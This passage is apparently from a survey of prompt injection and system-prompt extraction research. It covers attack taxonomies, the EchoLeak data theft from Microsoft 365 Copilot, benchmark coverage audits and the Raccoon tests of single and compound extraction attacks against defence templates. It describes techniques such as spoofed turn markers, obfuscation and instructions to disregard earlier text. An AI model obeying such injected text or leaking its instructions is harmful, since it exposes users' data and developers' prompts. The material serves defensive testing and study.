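Agent Security Bench has a large effect on these figures because its five wrappers supply 2,000 of the 4,663 templates. Three of these wrappers use only instruction manipulation, and they account for about two-thirds of all single-class templates. Without this benchmark, the share of templates with one or two classes would fall from 77% to about 59%.

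Counts of pairs can mislead in a similar way. Instruction manipulation appears in 99% of curated templates, so the count for any pair that includes it mostly reflects how common the other class is. This applies to the two most common pairs, instruction manipulation with structural spoofing (1,633 templates) and with social engineering (1,360).

Social engineering and scenario framing occur together in 482 templates, about 2.5 times as many as expected by chance. At least 70% of those templates come from BrowseSafe, a benchmark for browser agents, so the overlap may mostly reflect how one team wrote its tests. Structural spoofing and social engineering occur together in 428 templates, slightly fewer than expected by chance.

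Obfuscation appears alone in only 4 of 252 cases, and output coercion in only 3 of 391. This makes sense, since obfuscation needs an instruction to disguise, and a demand about the form of a reply usually accompanies a request for the reply itself, so a test of either class will nearly always test something else too.

Damianakis and Psounis suggest that testers first cover the six classes one by one, then vary the wording within each and try the classes that tend to occur together. This would at least reveal gaps that a count of prompts does not show. They have not shown that this approach finds failures faster than an unguided search.

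### Curated attacks and contest attacks

The LLMail-Inject sample looks very different from the curated templates. The table gives the percentage of templates with each class, first from the model's labels and then after a correction based on the 300 templates Damianakis labelled.

| | Curated, model's labels | LLMail-Inject, model's labels | Curated, corrected | LLMail-Inject, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
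| Instruction manipulation | 99.2 | 98.5 | 99.2 | 99.3 |
| Structural spoofing | 35.3 | 75.6 | 33.8 | 75.6 |
| Obfuscation | 5.4 | 68.7 | 4.6 | 63.2 |
| Social engineering | 29.5 | 66.6 | 27.5 | 59.3 |
| Scenario framing | 13.6 | 4.3 | 13.1 | 5.3 |
| Output coercion | 8.4 | 11.8 | 7.9 | 12.6 |
| One or two classes in total | 76.5 | 22.9 | 79.9 | 25.2 |

Obfuscation rises from 5% to 69%, and structural spoofing from 35% to 76%. The correction lowers some contest figures but leaves large gaps. In the last row, about three-quarters of the contest templates use three or more classes, so small combinations are typical of curated benchmarks but not of prompt injection in general.

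Damianakis and Psounis attribute the difference to the defences that contestants faced. This explanation is plausible because text classifiers give attackers a reason to disguise their instructions. Abdelnabi and colleagues report that leading teams often imitated the markers that separate turns in a conversation. Direct instructions worked on Phi-3, whereas GPT-4o-mini needed text that seemed to fit its assigned task.

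But the two groups differ in other ways. The contest sample has one setting, email, and nearly all its attacks have the same goal. It comes from the first 66,723 of 127,376 first-phase entries in the labelled release. These include every entry marked as having triggered the email tool, so successful attacks are overrepresented. The sample also leaves out the second phase, when the organisers removed special markers from the input, so structural spoofing might be less common in that phase. The comparison shows that curated benchmarks missed much of what contestants wrote, but not how much of the difference the defences caused.

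AgentDojo, InjecAgent, Agent Security Bench and AgentDyn, which researchers often use to evaluate agent defences, each cover two to four of the six classes, and none includes scenario framing. The injections in CyberSecEval and in a collection from Greshake and colleagues cover all six, but come from only 154 and 20 templates respectively. A defence could score well on AgentDojo without being tested against an attack that changes the model's supposed situation. Damianakis and Psounis therefore recommend that benchmarks report the share of their attacks in each class.

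None of these percentages measures how common a class is in real attacks. English dominates PICorpus, and its indirect attacks lean towards email assistants. The licence rule excludes data that companies keep private, including Lakera's full Gandalf logs of more than 40 million submissions. Estimating prevalence requires other evidence, such as a scan of 1.2 billion web addresses, cited by Damianakis and Psounis, that found more than 12,000 injections.

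### Thirteen disclosed incidents

A class's frequency is also a poor guide to how much damage it can do. Obfuscation appears in only 5% of curated templates, but a single disguised instruction could do serious harm if the model can send private files. To see what serious attacks look like, Damianakis and Psounis classified thirteen prompt injection incidents that security researchers disclosed between 2024 and 2026. Not counting documented variants, four incidents used one class, six used two and three used three.

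Instruction manipulation appeared in all thirteen incidents and structural spoofing in five. Social engineering, scenario framing and output coercion each appeared in two, and obfuscation in one. In one of the simplest cases, plain, visible text on a web page redirected OpenAI's Atlas browser. The 2024 attack on Slack's AI assistant combined an instruction with a fake system error.

EchoLeak, the best documented of the thirteen, affected Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read a company's emails and files. An outsider sent an employee an email containing instructions. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, it could retrieve that email along with confidential material and include some of that material in its answer in a form that sent it to the outsider's server without the employee clicking anything. Reddy and Gujral's *EchoLeak* (2025) describes how the attack got past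 an injection classifier, a filter on links in Copilot's answers, and browser rules that restricted outside content.

Researchers at Aim Security built a working demonstration of EchoLeak and reported it to Microsoft in January 2025. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May, and the details became public on 11 June. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) gives two official severity scores, 9.3 out of 10 from Microsoft and 7.5 from the US National Vulnerability Database. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case of prompt injection producing concrete data theft in a production system, but the evidence is the researchers' demonstration, and Microsoft knew of no attack on a customer.

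In PIAtlas, EchoLeak falls into just two classes. The email's author addressed the instructions to a human reader, which is instruction manipulation, and gave compliance as a reason not to mention the email, which is social engineering. Two of the three safeguards that failed dealt with how data left the system, which PIAtlas does not cover. Replaying the email against a model alone could show whether the model follows the instructions, but only a test of the whole application could show whether the data escapes.

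Many of the other incidents also combine simple wording with an ingenious route into or out of the application. The rarer classes are still unsafe to ignore, because the sample has only thirteen incidents, favours systems connected to tools, and omits related cases such as ShadowLeak, a 2025 demonstration against ChatGPT's Deep Research agent. Researchers proving that a flaw exists can also stop at the first attack that works, so the incidents show how little an attack may need but don't cover the full range of attacks that would succeed.

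### Whether six classes are enough

Damianakis and Psounis treat six as a working number and say what would change it. A new class would have to meet four conditions:

- It works through a part of the text that no existing class covers.
- It cannot be a technique within an existing class.
- It appears in at least three independent public sources or incidents.
- It has its own kind of defence.

Two classes should merge if models turn out to read their parts in a single decision, or if every technique in one would fit the other without changing how it works. The researchers accept that social engineering and scenario framing could reasonably form one class, but merging them would lose the distinction between giving a reason to comply and presenting a changed situation.

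The fourth condition is odd because it would prevent PIAtlas from giving a class to a new kind of attack that has no specific defence, even though testers would especially need to know about such an attack.

To test the coverage of the six classes, Damianakis and Psounis collected the categories of 44 earlier taxonomies, standards and labelling schemes. None of the 1,488 categories required a seventh class. Of these, 779 fitted at least one of the six, and the other 709 described something else, such as a goal or delivery channel.

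This support is weaker than it looks from the numbers. The researchers did the matching themselves, and they could place any category that didn't describe how an attack is built outside the scheme. Any injection without a more specific class also falls under instruction manipulation, so an unfamiliar attack would not necessarily show up as a gap. A stronger test would keep the six parts fixed, change something else about the attack, and see whether models became more likely to comply.

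A separate experiment tested whether a program would group attacks with the same construction together without access to their labels. It used an encoder, a model that turns text into numbers, with instructions to focus on each curated template's rhetorical strategy and ignore its topic. An algorithm then sorted the results into 33 clusters. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match, the clusters scored 0.51 for agreement with the PIAtlas labels. Grouping the templates by benchmark scored 0.40.

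The clusters therefore partly reflected how the templates were built, but they also reflected each benchmark's style. Two templates from different benchmarks with identical techniques landed in the same cluster only 0.2% of the time, compared with 4.8% for random pairs. The experiment gives some support to the labels within a benchmark but very little across benchmarks, where a common set of categories would be most useful.

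### PIAtlas beside the security standards

Security teams are more likely to know three other schemes. NIST, the US standards agency, publishes a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. OWASP includes prompt injection in its list of risks for language model applications, and the non-profit MITRE maintains ATLAS, a public knowledge base of attacks on AI systems. Executive Offense's *The Arcanum Prompt Injection Taxonomy 1.6.1* presents a fourth scheme, Arcanum, as a map for auditors and penetration testers. The latest release expanded the taxonomy from 107 entries to 172.

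| Scheme | How it sorts attacks | Where construction appears |
|---|---|---|
| NIST | The attacker's objective and required capabilities | Some techniques and examples |
| OWASP | Delivery, spread and encoding | Encoding and a few examples |
| MITRE ATLAS | Tactics, then techniques | Three named techniques and a list of jailbreak strategies |
| Arcanum | Intents, techniques, evasions and inputs | Techniques and evasions |
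| PIAtlas | The part of the text that changes | All six classes |

A security team deciding which parts of an email assistant to protect needs to consider goals and channels, which PIAtlas leaves out. PIAtlas is more useful for checking whether a set of test messages is varied, because a hundred messages with different goals and channels might all use the same construction.

Structural spoofing is the clearest gap in the earlier schemes. Damianakis and Psounis compared 29 of them in most detail, and only eight of those name it as a category. MITRE ATLAS does, but NIST and OWASP do not. A team that built its tests from the NIST or OWASP list could easily miss a technique used in three-quarters of the sampled LLMail-Inject attacks.

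## A database of published attacks and an audit of what benchmarks cover

PICorpus and the competition releases store attack texts, but many techniques first appear in research papers, so somebody has to read those papers to keep a library current. Promptfoo, a company that makes a testing tool for AI applications, maintains a public catalogue of such research. In May 2026, four researchers at the security company Palo Alto Networks used it to list the attacks in 932 papers, then checked how many kinds of attack the main public benchmarks test.

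### What a database entry records

Each entry in Promptfoo's *LLM Security Database* summarises published research. New papers join a queue, and a person reviews and approves each entry before it appears. The database grew from 959 entries on 21 July 2026 to 985 on 9 September, a net gain of about one every two days. The front page gives the date of the newest analysis and shows a "Review due" notice if 14 days pass without a new one. A recent date shows that people are still adding entries, but they may not have rechecked the old ones. OpenAI (2026) announced in March that it was acquiring Promptfoo, so the database may come to belong to a company whose models appear in it.

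One recent entry in Promptfoo's database, *Black-Box System Prompt Leakage in Real-World LLM Applications*, describes a June 2026 paper, the harm that leaked prompts can cause, the affected systems, the models tested and some steps developers can take. An evidence section links the main claims to sections of the paper. The entry also states what access the attacker needs and that no independent reproduction has been documented. Promptfoo does not rate the severity.

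The entry refers to the paper for examples and, unlike a record in an attack library, has no template or payload, so a tester who wants to try the technique must still write or obtain a test.

The entry's catalogue number is Promptfoo's own and has no official standing. MITRE's standard list of software weaknesses includes an entry for prompt injection, but that entry describes the general flaw and does not distinguish between techniques.

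The categories are also loose. Promptfoo's *Prompt leaking* category has 23 entries, but not all of them describe ways to extract a system prompt. One covers copying the rules of a safety filter, another covers jailbreaks over several turns, and an older one covers fine-tuning that weakens a model's safety training.

### From 932 papers to 2,521 groups

*Talk is (Not) Cheap* (Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues, 2026) covers 932 papers taken from Promptfoo's database in April 2026. The study included only attacks on models in use, not attacks on training. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro read each paper and listed every named attack, with a description, an example and a note on whether the paper claimed it as new. The researchers instructed the model to exclude defences, metrics and umbrella terms. It found 6,366 mentions of attacks in 863 papers and none in the other 69.

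Many mentions were repeats, so the researchers standardised the names, merged known aliases and removed duplicates. This reduced the total by 60.4%, to 2,521 attack groups. They compiled more than 50 clusters of variant names by hand and wrote rules to stop a broad category from absorbing one of its members.

The researchers then matched the groups to a taxonomy of 507 entries (430 attack types and 77 methods of generating attacks). About 5% of groups matched an entry by name, and Gemini classified the rest by mechanism. After a manual review, they dropped 161 groups that were not attacks or fell outside the study's scope.

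The 507 entries include 106 that no paper in the collection mentions. The researchers added these from other security literature and their own reasoning about possible threats. Sixty other entries are broad enough to hold at least ten techniques each, and one of them, for altered images, holds 126.

Only about 20% of the attack mentions in papers from the first half of 2026 were claims of a new attack. Someone updating a library from recent papers will therefore spend much of their time recognising old attacks.

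### How accurate the classification is

Human reviewers accepted 184 of 200 Gemini classifications, or 92.0%. Twelve of the 16 errors put an attack in the right category but under the wrong entry, which would not affect broad totals. But when two experts worked independently, one accepted 92% of the classifications and the other 72%, mostly because the stricter expert wanted more specific entries.

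Accuracy was 73.3% (11 of 15) for information disclosure, the category that includes prompt extraction. With so few examples, the true rate could plausibly range from about 48% to 89%.

To check for attacks that Gemini had missed, an expert examined 13 papers and found 85 attacks described in enough detail to understand. Gemini had listed 76 of them (89.4% recall), and everything it listed was a genuine attack. The nine it missed were all lesser known, and a library is also more likely to lack such attacks. The expert could see Gemini's list while examining eight of the papers, which may have made further omissions harder to notice.

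### One attack under 29 names

Greedy Coordinate Gradient, or GCG, is a 2023 method that uses a model's internal calculations to search for text that makes the model more likely to comply with a harmful request. Iyer and colleagues found 29 names for it across 376 papers. AutoDAN, another automated method, had 11 names across 259 papers. A manual check also found 16 cases of the opposite problem, in which different methods shared one label.

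Unmerged aliases make a library look larger than it is. Suppose a library lists 50 attack names, of which 20 refer to one technique, 10 refer to another, and the other 20 each refer to a different technique. The library then holds 22 techniques. A team that tests only the 30 names for the first two techniques has used 60% of the list but covered 9% of the techniques.

The aliases also distort success rates. If only the technique with 20 names works against the recipe assistant, the success rate is 40% when the team counts names and about 5% when it counts techniques.

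Merging attack categories too freely overstates coverage. If a maintainer filed translation and encoding under one name, a test of translation alone would appear to cover both.

Iyer and colleagues put GCG and the text it produces in separate groups because GCG is a search method and the text is an attack. Someone who only wants to know how many kinds of text to test might reasonably count the two as one.

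### Four targets and six techniques

Iyer and colleagues also place each taxonomy entry in a grid of four targets and six techniques. The targets are safety bypass (producing harmful content), system and tool hijacking (taking unauthorised actions), information exfiltration (revealing private information) and service disruption (making the service slow, expensive or unreliable). They come from STRIDE, a standard list of threats in software security.

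The techniques differ in which defence they get past:

- **Instructional:** the model's ranking of instructions.
- **Persuasion:** the training that teaches it to refuse.
- **Obfuscation:** filters on its input.
- **Cross-modal:** safety measures that work only on text.
- **Indirect injection:** the boundary between trusted instructions and outside material.
- **Model internals:** protections in the model's architecture and the way it generates text.

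The grid suits prompt extraction better than instruction override. If a note on a web page makes the recipe assistant mention football, the attack has no obvious row because the output is harmless, no tool runs and nothing leaks.

The researchers read the documentation of three benchmarks and marked the cells each one covers. HarmBench (H) uses 18 attack methods to test whether models produce harmful content. InjecAgent (I) and AgentDojo (A) test indirect injection against agents that use tools. The numbers below are taxonomy entries. An asterisk marks partial coverage, meaning the benchmark includes one to four relevant methods but does not focus on them.

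| Target | Instructional | Persuasion | Obfuscation | Cross-modal | Indirect injection | Model internals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety bypass | 78 (H*) | 108 (H) | 125 (H) | 53 (H*) | 0 | 13 |
| System and tool hijacking | 9 | 4 | 2 | 8 | 45 (I, A) | 0 |
| Information exfiltration | 10 | 8 | 4 | 0 | 0 (I, A) | 13 |
| Service disruption | 13 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 7 |

Together the benchmarks cover at most six of the 24 cells (25%), or four (17%) without the two partially covered cells. The researchers also checked AdvBench, JailbreakBench and StrongREJECT, which add no new cells.

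Iyer and colleagues write that the three main benchmarks, HarmBench, InjecAgent and AgentDojo, have no cells in common. HarmBench shares no cells with the two agent benchmarks, but the researchers' own grid puts InjecAgent and AgentDojo in the same two cells.

### The gap in prompt extraction

Prompt extraction belongs in the information exfiltration row. The six benchmarks cover only one cell in that row, indirect injection, and the taxonomy has no entries in that cell. All 35 exfiltration entries therefore fall in cells that none of the six covers.

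The tests behind that one covered cell are mainly about users' private data. *InjecAgent* (Zhan, Liang and colleagues, 2024) contains 32 instructions to steal data such as medical records and saved payment methods. An attack succeeds only if the agent fetches the data with one tool and sends it to the attacker with another. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) includes the goal of emailing a user's security code to an attacker. Passing these tests would not show that an assistant keeps its system prompt private.

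Such attacks are possible even though the indirect injection cell shows zero. EchoLeak, the email attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, seems to fit there. The zero probably has more to do with how the researchers classified attacks, since they assigned 45 of their 49 indirect injection entries to hijacking.

A cell without a letter may also have a benchmark that the audit left out. Tensor Trust's extraction benchmark is one example, and Debenedetti and colleagues cite earlier tests of prompt stealing. *Breaking Agent Backbones* (Bazinska, Mathys and colleagues, 2025) introduced another, b<sup>3</sup>, which has ten simulated applications, including a cycling coach with a confidential system prompt and a shopping assistant with a confidential list of tools.

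To score a leak from the cycling coach, b<sup>3</sup> measures the share r of the real prompt's words that reappear in the same order. Even unrelated texts share some words, so the score ignores the first 10%:

score = max(r − 0.1, 0) / 0.9.

A reply that recovers 55% of the words scores 0.5. This gives credit for partial leaks, but possibly almost none for a paraphrase.

The attacks in b<sup>3</sup> came from a closed trial of an online game with 947 recruited players. The players wrote 194,331 distinct attacks, of which 10,935 succeeded, and the benchmark uses 210 of the strongest. Bazinska and colleagues withheld the most effective attacks from the public dataset. The average public attack scores 0.18 across models and defences, compared with 0.56 for the 210 in the benchmark, so a team that tests with only the public data could easily underestimate its exposure.

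The service disruption row also has slightly more coverage than it shows. One b<sup>3</sup> test plants an entry in a chatbot's memory to make it change the subject. AgentDojo records how often an agent still completes the user's task during an attack, which Debenedetti and colleagues treat as a form of robustness to denial of service. Iyer and colleagues' claim that the six benchmarks do not measure cost or delay is better supported. One attack they cite made models use up to 46 times as many reasoning tokens while still answering correctly, so a test that checked only the answers would miss it.

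### How much the 25% figure means

The percentage gives every cell equal weight, although some matter little to a particular application. If the recipe assistant accepts only text and runs on another company's model, its developer might set aside the cross-modal and model internals columns. The benchmarks cover five of the remaining 16 cells, or 31%. An email assistant that accepts images would need a different selection.

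Five cells have no taxonomy entries. Iyer and colleagues regard three as plausible attacks that happened to be missing from the papers they used. The other two would require an attacker to get past two defences at once, so they may stay rare.

Weighting the cells by their number of entries raises coverage to about 80%, because the benchmarks concentrate on the attacks that researchers study most. Iyer and colleagues reject this figure because it measures research attention. They are right that it is a poor measure of risk, but counting cells equally does not measure risk either.

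Benchmarks may also test a covered cell only shallowly. InjecAgent combines 17 user requests with 62 attacker instructions to make 1,054 cases. It runs each case with the bare instruction and again with one fixed sentence in front, so the cases vary little in wording.

The sample of papers is also incomplete. Promptfoo publishes no formal criteria for including a paper, and the collection contained only 8 of the 26 relevant attack papers cited by an independent survey. Iyer and colleagues found that their taxonomy already included the techniques from the other 18, because papers in the collection had mentioned them. Adding the missing papers would not change which cells the benchmarks cover, but it could change the number of entries in each cell and therefore the 80% figure.

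The choice of grid has a larger effect on measured coverage. Bazinska and colleagues list six attacker objectives and find that AgentDojo covers three and InjecAgent two, but on the Palo Alto Networks grid both benchmarks cover two cells. Damianakis and Psounis count coverage by class of construction and get yet another result. Bazinska and colleagues' own benchmark covers all six objectives, but they chose its tests to fit their own list.

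## Raccoon, a test of single and combined prompt extraction techniques

The six benchmarks in the Palo Alto Networks audit barely test prompt extraction, and counting the cells they cover cannot show whether two techniques work better together than apart. *Raccoon* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) was an early controlled test of that question for extraction. Newer models have replaced the seven it tested, so its percentages are a poor guide to current systems. Earlier work on instruction override had already formally described combined attacks.

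### A combined attack on ordinary tasks

Liu, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *Formalizing and Benchmarking Prompt Injection Attacks and Defenses*, describe an injection as a function. The application's original task has an instruction s<sub>t</sub> and data x<sub>t</sub>, and the injected task has its own instruction s<sub>e</sub> and data x<sub>e</sub>. An attack A turns these into altered data,

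x̃ = A(x<sub>t</sub>, s<sub>e</sub>, x<sub>e</sub>),

which the model reads along with s<sub>t</sub>. Each known attack is then one choice of A, and combining several attacks is simply another choice.

Liu and colleagues compared simply adding a new task with three techniques: inserting characters that suggest a break in the text, telling the model to disregard what came before, and falsely indicating that the original task is finished. Their combined attack uses all three. They tested every pairing of seven ordinary tasks, such as spam detection and grammar correction. On GPT-4, simply adding a task scored 0.62 on average, the individual techniques scored between 0.65 and 0.70, and the combined attack scored about 0.75.

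These scores measure how well the model performed the injected task, not the attack success rate. GPT-4 averaged about 0.76 when asked to do the same tasks directly, so the combined attack came very close to the ceiling, but the plain version had already reached four-fifths of it. The experiment never tested the devices in pairs, so it doesn't show whether two would have done as well as three. The attacker in this set-up controls only the data and never asks for the system prompt.

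### How Raccoon was assembled

Wang and colleagues started from the attack categories in Tensor Trust and HackAPrompt, removed those unrelated to extraction, and merged some that were too narrow. This left 14 categories, which fall roughly into four groups.

| Group | Categories | How they work |
|---|---|---|
| Changing the situation | Cognitive hacking, context manipulation, special case | Present a fictional setting, an apparent new context or an exception to the rules |
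| Competing with the instructions | Context ignoring, distractor instructions, instruction repetition, refusal suppression | Dismiss earlier text, draw attention elsewhere, repeat the request or discourage a refusal |
| Shaping the reply | Prefix injection, few-shot prompt, fill in the blank | Dictate how the reply begins, give examples of compliance or leave text to complete |
| Disguise | Obfuscation, translation, payload splitting, defined dictionary | Encode the request or reply, change its language, divide it up or put it in a data structure |

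The researchers first hoped to take their attacks from Tensor Trust's 569 extraction samples. But GPT-4 sorted most of the samples into a few categories, and the game's extraction task was much simpler than theirs, so they adapted some samples and wrote the rest. Two researchers independently wrote at least five examples for each category. Together they chose three per category, dropping any that were unclear, too similar to others or ineffective in early trials. This produced 42 single attacks.

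Raccoon uses the term "single" loosely, since its published example of obfuscation also specifies the start of the reply, which is how prefix injection works. The example would receive labels from more than one class under the PIAtlas rules.

For the compound attacks, Wang and colleagues chose five categories based on their performance on GPT-4-1106, a version from November 2023. They picked the three most effective (prefix injection, distractor instructions and special case), a middling one (context manipulation) and a weak one (payload splitting). They then combined each of the ten possible pairs by hand into one message.

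The system prompts came from custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT that users set up with their own instructions. Wang and colleagues collected more than 48,000 listings, sampled 200 at random and obtained the prompts of 197 by hand. They gave these prompts to each model through its programming interface or on their own machines, so they knew exactly what text the model had received, even if a prompt differed slightly from what its developer wrote.

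Raccoon also includes 14 defence templates gathered from Twitter, GitHub and the custom GPTs. Each template adds instructions to keep the system prompt private, ranging from a few sentences to a long list of rules. The scoring excludes the template's text, so only the original prompt counts towards a leak.

### When a reply counts as a leak

Raccoon scores replies with ROUGE-L recall, a measure designed for evaluating summaries and the same as the share r in the b<sup>3</sup> score. It is the length of the longest sequence of the prompt's words (in practice, tokens) that appears in the same order in the reply, even with other words in between, divided by the length of the prompt. Unlike b<sup>3</sup>, Raccoon gives no partial credit. An attack succeeds if recall is above 0.8 and fails if it is below. An attack's success rate is the share of the 197 prompts that it extracts.

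*Effective Prompt Extraction from Language Models* (Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito, 2023) had already used the same measure with a cut-off of 0.9. It compared this recall test with a stricter one that required every sentence of the prompt to appear exactly, which even a change in capital letters or spacing can prevent. Averaged over three sets of prompts, GPT-4 leaked its prompt in 63% of cases by the stricter test and 86% by the recall test.

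Recall stays high after small changes like these, but not after a thorough paraphrase. Suppose the recipe assistant has this ten-word system prompt: "Discuss only cooking. Suggest vegetarian recipes first. Keep answers short."

| Reply | Words matched in order | Recall | Counts as a leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| The full prompt after a friendly introduction | 10 | 1.0 | Yes |
| "I discuss only cooking, offer meat-free recipes before others and keep my answers brief." | 6 | 0.6 | No |
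| The same three sentences in reverse order | 4 | 0.4 | No |
| The full prompt with "never" before "keep" | 10 | 1.0 | Yes |

The second and third replies disclose all three rules but count as failures, while the fourth reverses one rule and counts as a complete leak. *Extracting System Prompt of LLM Services in Complex (Agentic) Settings* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example with an instruction about a user's calendar. A version with the opposite meaning scored 84 out of 100 on ROUGE-L, but a reworded version with the same meaning scored 27.

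Studies with different cut-offs can also report different leak rates for identical replies. *LeakDojo* (2026), which measures leaks of retrieved documents, sets its cut-off at 0.5, and the paraphrase about meat-free recipes would pass it.

Raccoon's scoring is especially likely to miss leaks in two of its own attack categories, obfuscation and translation, which may ask for the system prompt in code or in another language. Toyer and colleagues had already warned that comparing strings fails when a leak is rephrased or encoded. Wang and colleagues describe no step for decoding or translating replies before scoring them, so a complete leak in French would probably count as a failed attack.

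Jawad and Brunel (2025), in *PSM*, show how much a word-overlap test can miss. They ran 59 Raccoon templates against three newer models, using 30 synthetic system prompts in the style of real applications. They scored each reply by word-overlap recall, with a cut-off of 0.9, and also asked a language model whether the reply contained a paraphrase of the prompt. The results below are average success rates without a defence.

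| Model | Recall above 0.9 | Language model's judgement |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 2% | 42% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 61% | 59% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 15% | 27% |

The two methods nearly agree for GPT-4.1-mini but differ widely for GPT-5-mini, which seems to reword its instructions more often than it copies them. A developer who relied on recall alone would conclude that GPT-5-mini hardly ever leaks. Jawad and Brunel report no human check of the judge, so its 42% figure may be too high, but recall's 2% would be right only if nearly all the extra leaks the judge found were mistakes.

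### Results with and without a defence

Wang and colleagues tested single and compound attacks, each with and without a defence, for a total of four settings. In the table, the first number in each cell is the success rate of the strongest attack. The second is the average success rate of the best attack in each category. For the defended settings, they calculated both numbers separately for each of the 14 templates and then averaged each across the templates.

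| Model | Single, no defence | Compound, no defence | Single, defended | Compound, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-70b-chat | 0.95 / 0.70 | 0.92 / 0.46 | 0.90 / 0.57 | 0.90 / 0.38 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.94 / 0.62 | 0.93 / 0.56 | 0.92 / 0.52 | 0.90 / 0.38 |
| Gemini-Pro | 0.95 / 0.54 | 0.87 / 0.37 | 0.60 / 0.23 | 0.80 / 0.32 |
| GPT-3.5-0613 | 0.91 / 0.44 | 0.91 / 0.35 | 0.61 / 0.23 | 0.77 / 0.21 |
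| GPT-3.5-1106 | 0.84 / 0.32 | 0.88 / 0.33 | 0.26 / 0.09 | 0.53 / 0.12 |
| GPT-3.5-0125 | 0.94 / 0.38 | 0.92 / 0.36 | 0.57 / 0.20 | 0.71 / 0.19 |
| GPT-4-1106 | 0.99 / 0.54 | 0.96 / 0.66 | 0.03 / 0.01 | 0.05 / 0.01 |

Without a defence, for every model, at least one single attack extracted more than 80% of the prompts. Adding a defence helped GPT-4-1106 most, reducing its worst-case extraction rate from 0.99 to 0.03 for single attacks and from 0.96 to 0.05 for compound attacks. The same defence templates barely changed the worst-case rate for Llama 2 and Mixtral, the two open models.

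Wang and colleagues suggest that OpenAI had given the 1106 versions stronger safety training. They are guessing from outside OpenAI, but stronger training would explain why GPT-3.5-1106 also benefited more than the versions before and after it. A defence written in the system prompt is an instruction, so it can only help if the model gives it more weight than the attacker's request.

The defended figures are averages over templates, but a developer normally uses only one. An average worst case of 0.03 could include a template that let an attack through about 40% of the time, if the other 13 never failed. Longer templates generally protected better, but they also contained more kinds of rules, so length may not have been the cause.

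### Whether compound attacks beat defences

Wang and colleagues conclude that the five proprietary models, from OpenAI and Google, are more vulnerable to compound attacks than to single ones when they have a defence. The worst-case figures support this, with the maximum rising for all five models. It rises from 0.26 to 0.53 for GPT-3.5-1106 and from 0.60 to 0.80 for Gemini-Pro, but only from 0.03 to 0.05 for GPT-4-1106. These increases are more impressive because there were only ten compound attacks and 42 single ones, and a larger set is more likely to include a very strong attack.

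The averages rise for only two of the five models, Gemini-Pro and GPT-3.5-1106. They fall slightly for the other two versions of GPT-3.5 and stay at 0.01 for GPT-4-1106. Combining techniques therefore improved the attacker's best option but made little difference to how a typical attack performed.

Neither comparison is entirely fair. The single average covers all 14 categories, while the compound average covers only pairs drawn from five, three of which the researchers chose because they were strong. But each single category gets the best of three attempts, while each pair gets only one. These choices bias the result in opposite directions, and the averages alone don't show which effect is larger.

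A better comparison is between each compound attack and its own two components. The compound attack beat both components in 7 of 70 cases (ten attacks on each of seven models) without a defence, and in 25 of 70 with one. Wang and colleagues cite this comparison as evidence that compound attacks are more effective against defences.

But for each model, the defended result comes from whichever of the 14 templates produced the most wins for compound attacks. Picking the best of 14 results raises the count even if defences make no difference. Suppose each compound attack had a 10% chance of beating both its components under every template, the same as the rate without a defence. If the results were independent, the best template would have nearly three wins out of ten on average, compared with the reported average of about 3.6.

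Real results would not be independent, because every template is tested with the same ten attacks, and this dependence would reduce the inflation. Some of the increase may therefore be genuine. A comparison averaged over all 14 templates would have shown whether it was.

The defended counts for GPT-3.5-0125 also contain an error: the paper reports that four compound attacks beat both components but only three beat at least one, which is impossible. GPT-4-1106 contributes four of the 25 defended wins, but compound attacks on it had an average success rate of only 0.01, so a win on 197 prompts may come down to one or two extra leaks. Even with the most favourable template, at most four of the ten compound attacks beat both components on any model.

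### Better at evading, harder to follow

Wang and colleagues propose that combining techniques may help an attack get past a defence, but also makes the instruction more complicated, so a model may fail to carry it out. Without a defence to evade, combining techniques only adds difficulty.

This fits several of the results. Without a defence, compound attacks had a clearly higher average than single attacks only on GPT-4-1106, the model that followed instructions best. On Llama 2, the average dropped from 0.70 for single attacks to 0.46 for compound ones. The strongest models can also be harder to attack when defended, since a model that follows complicated requests well may follow a defence well too.

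The low compound scores may reflect the weakness of payload splitting more than any general difficulty with combining techniques. Payload splitting appears in four of the ten compound attacks, and Wang and colleagues found that it worked only on GPT-4-1106. GPT-3.5-0613 averaged 0.35 on compound attacks and 0.44 on single ones. If the four attacks with payload splitting had all failed on that model, the other six would have averaged 0.58.

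Raccoon cannot separate the two effects because it records only whether the prompt leaked. A further test could keep each attack's construction but replace its goal with something harmless, such as repeating a recipe the user has just supplied. If the model failed at that too, the instruction was probably too hard to follow. If it repeated the recipe but withheld the system prompt, the defence or the model's training was a more likely reason. Liu and colleagues included this kind of baseline, measuring how well each model did the injected task without an attack.

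A more recent benchmark compares single and compound attacks under tighter controls, although it tests indirect injection in agents. *Beyond Instruction Override* (Zhang, Bertran and colleagues, 2026) has 90 cases, and within each case only the planted text changes, while the user's task, the attacker, the text's location and the harmful outcome stay fixed. Each case has one compound attack and a set of single attacks, each of which tries to influence one part of the agent's decision, such as its view of the rules or of the current facts. Human annotators agreed with the assigned part for 96.4% of the single attacks they checked, so what counts as a single attack is clearer than in Raccoon. However, each case allows up to three versions of each single attack but only one compound attack, so comparing the best results would again favour the single attacks.

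### What newer models change

*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) cautions that old success rates may not carry over to newer models, but the results for GPT-5-mini show that Raccoon's templates still have some use. Measuring a current leak rate requires a new run and a scoring method that recognises paraphrases.

There is less new evidence on combined techniques. Jawad and Brunel wrote 50 extraction attacks that each joined three known techniques, and reported success rates near 100% on several models, including GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. They gave no results for the three techniques separately, so it is unclear whether combining them caused the high success rates.

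Raccoon's compound attacks each combine only two categories, and Wang and colleagues left larger combinations for future work because of limited resources. All of Raccoon's attacks also fit in a single message, so the benchmark cannot measure what an attacker might gain by trying something else after a refusal. The 2026 agents JustAsk and Nevan adapt this way, choosing among known techniques over several turns.

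## garak, a scanner with a built-in attack library

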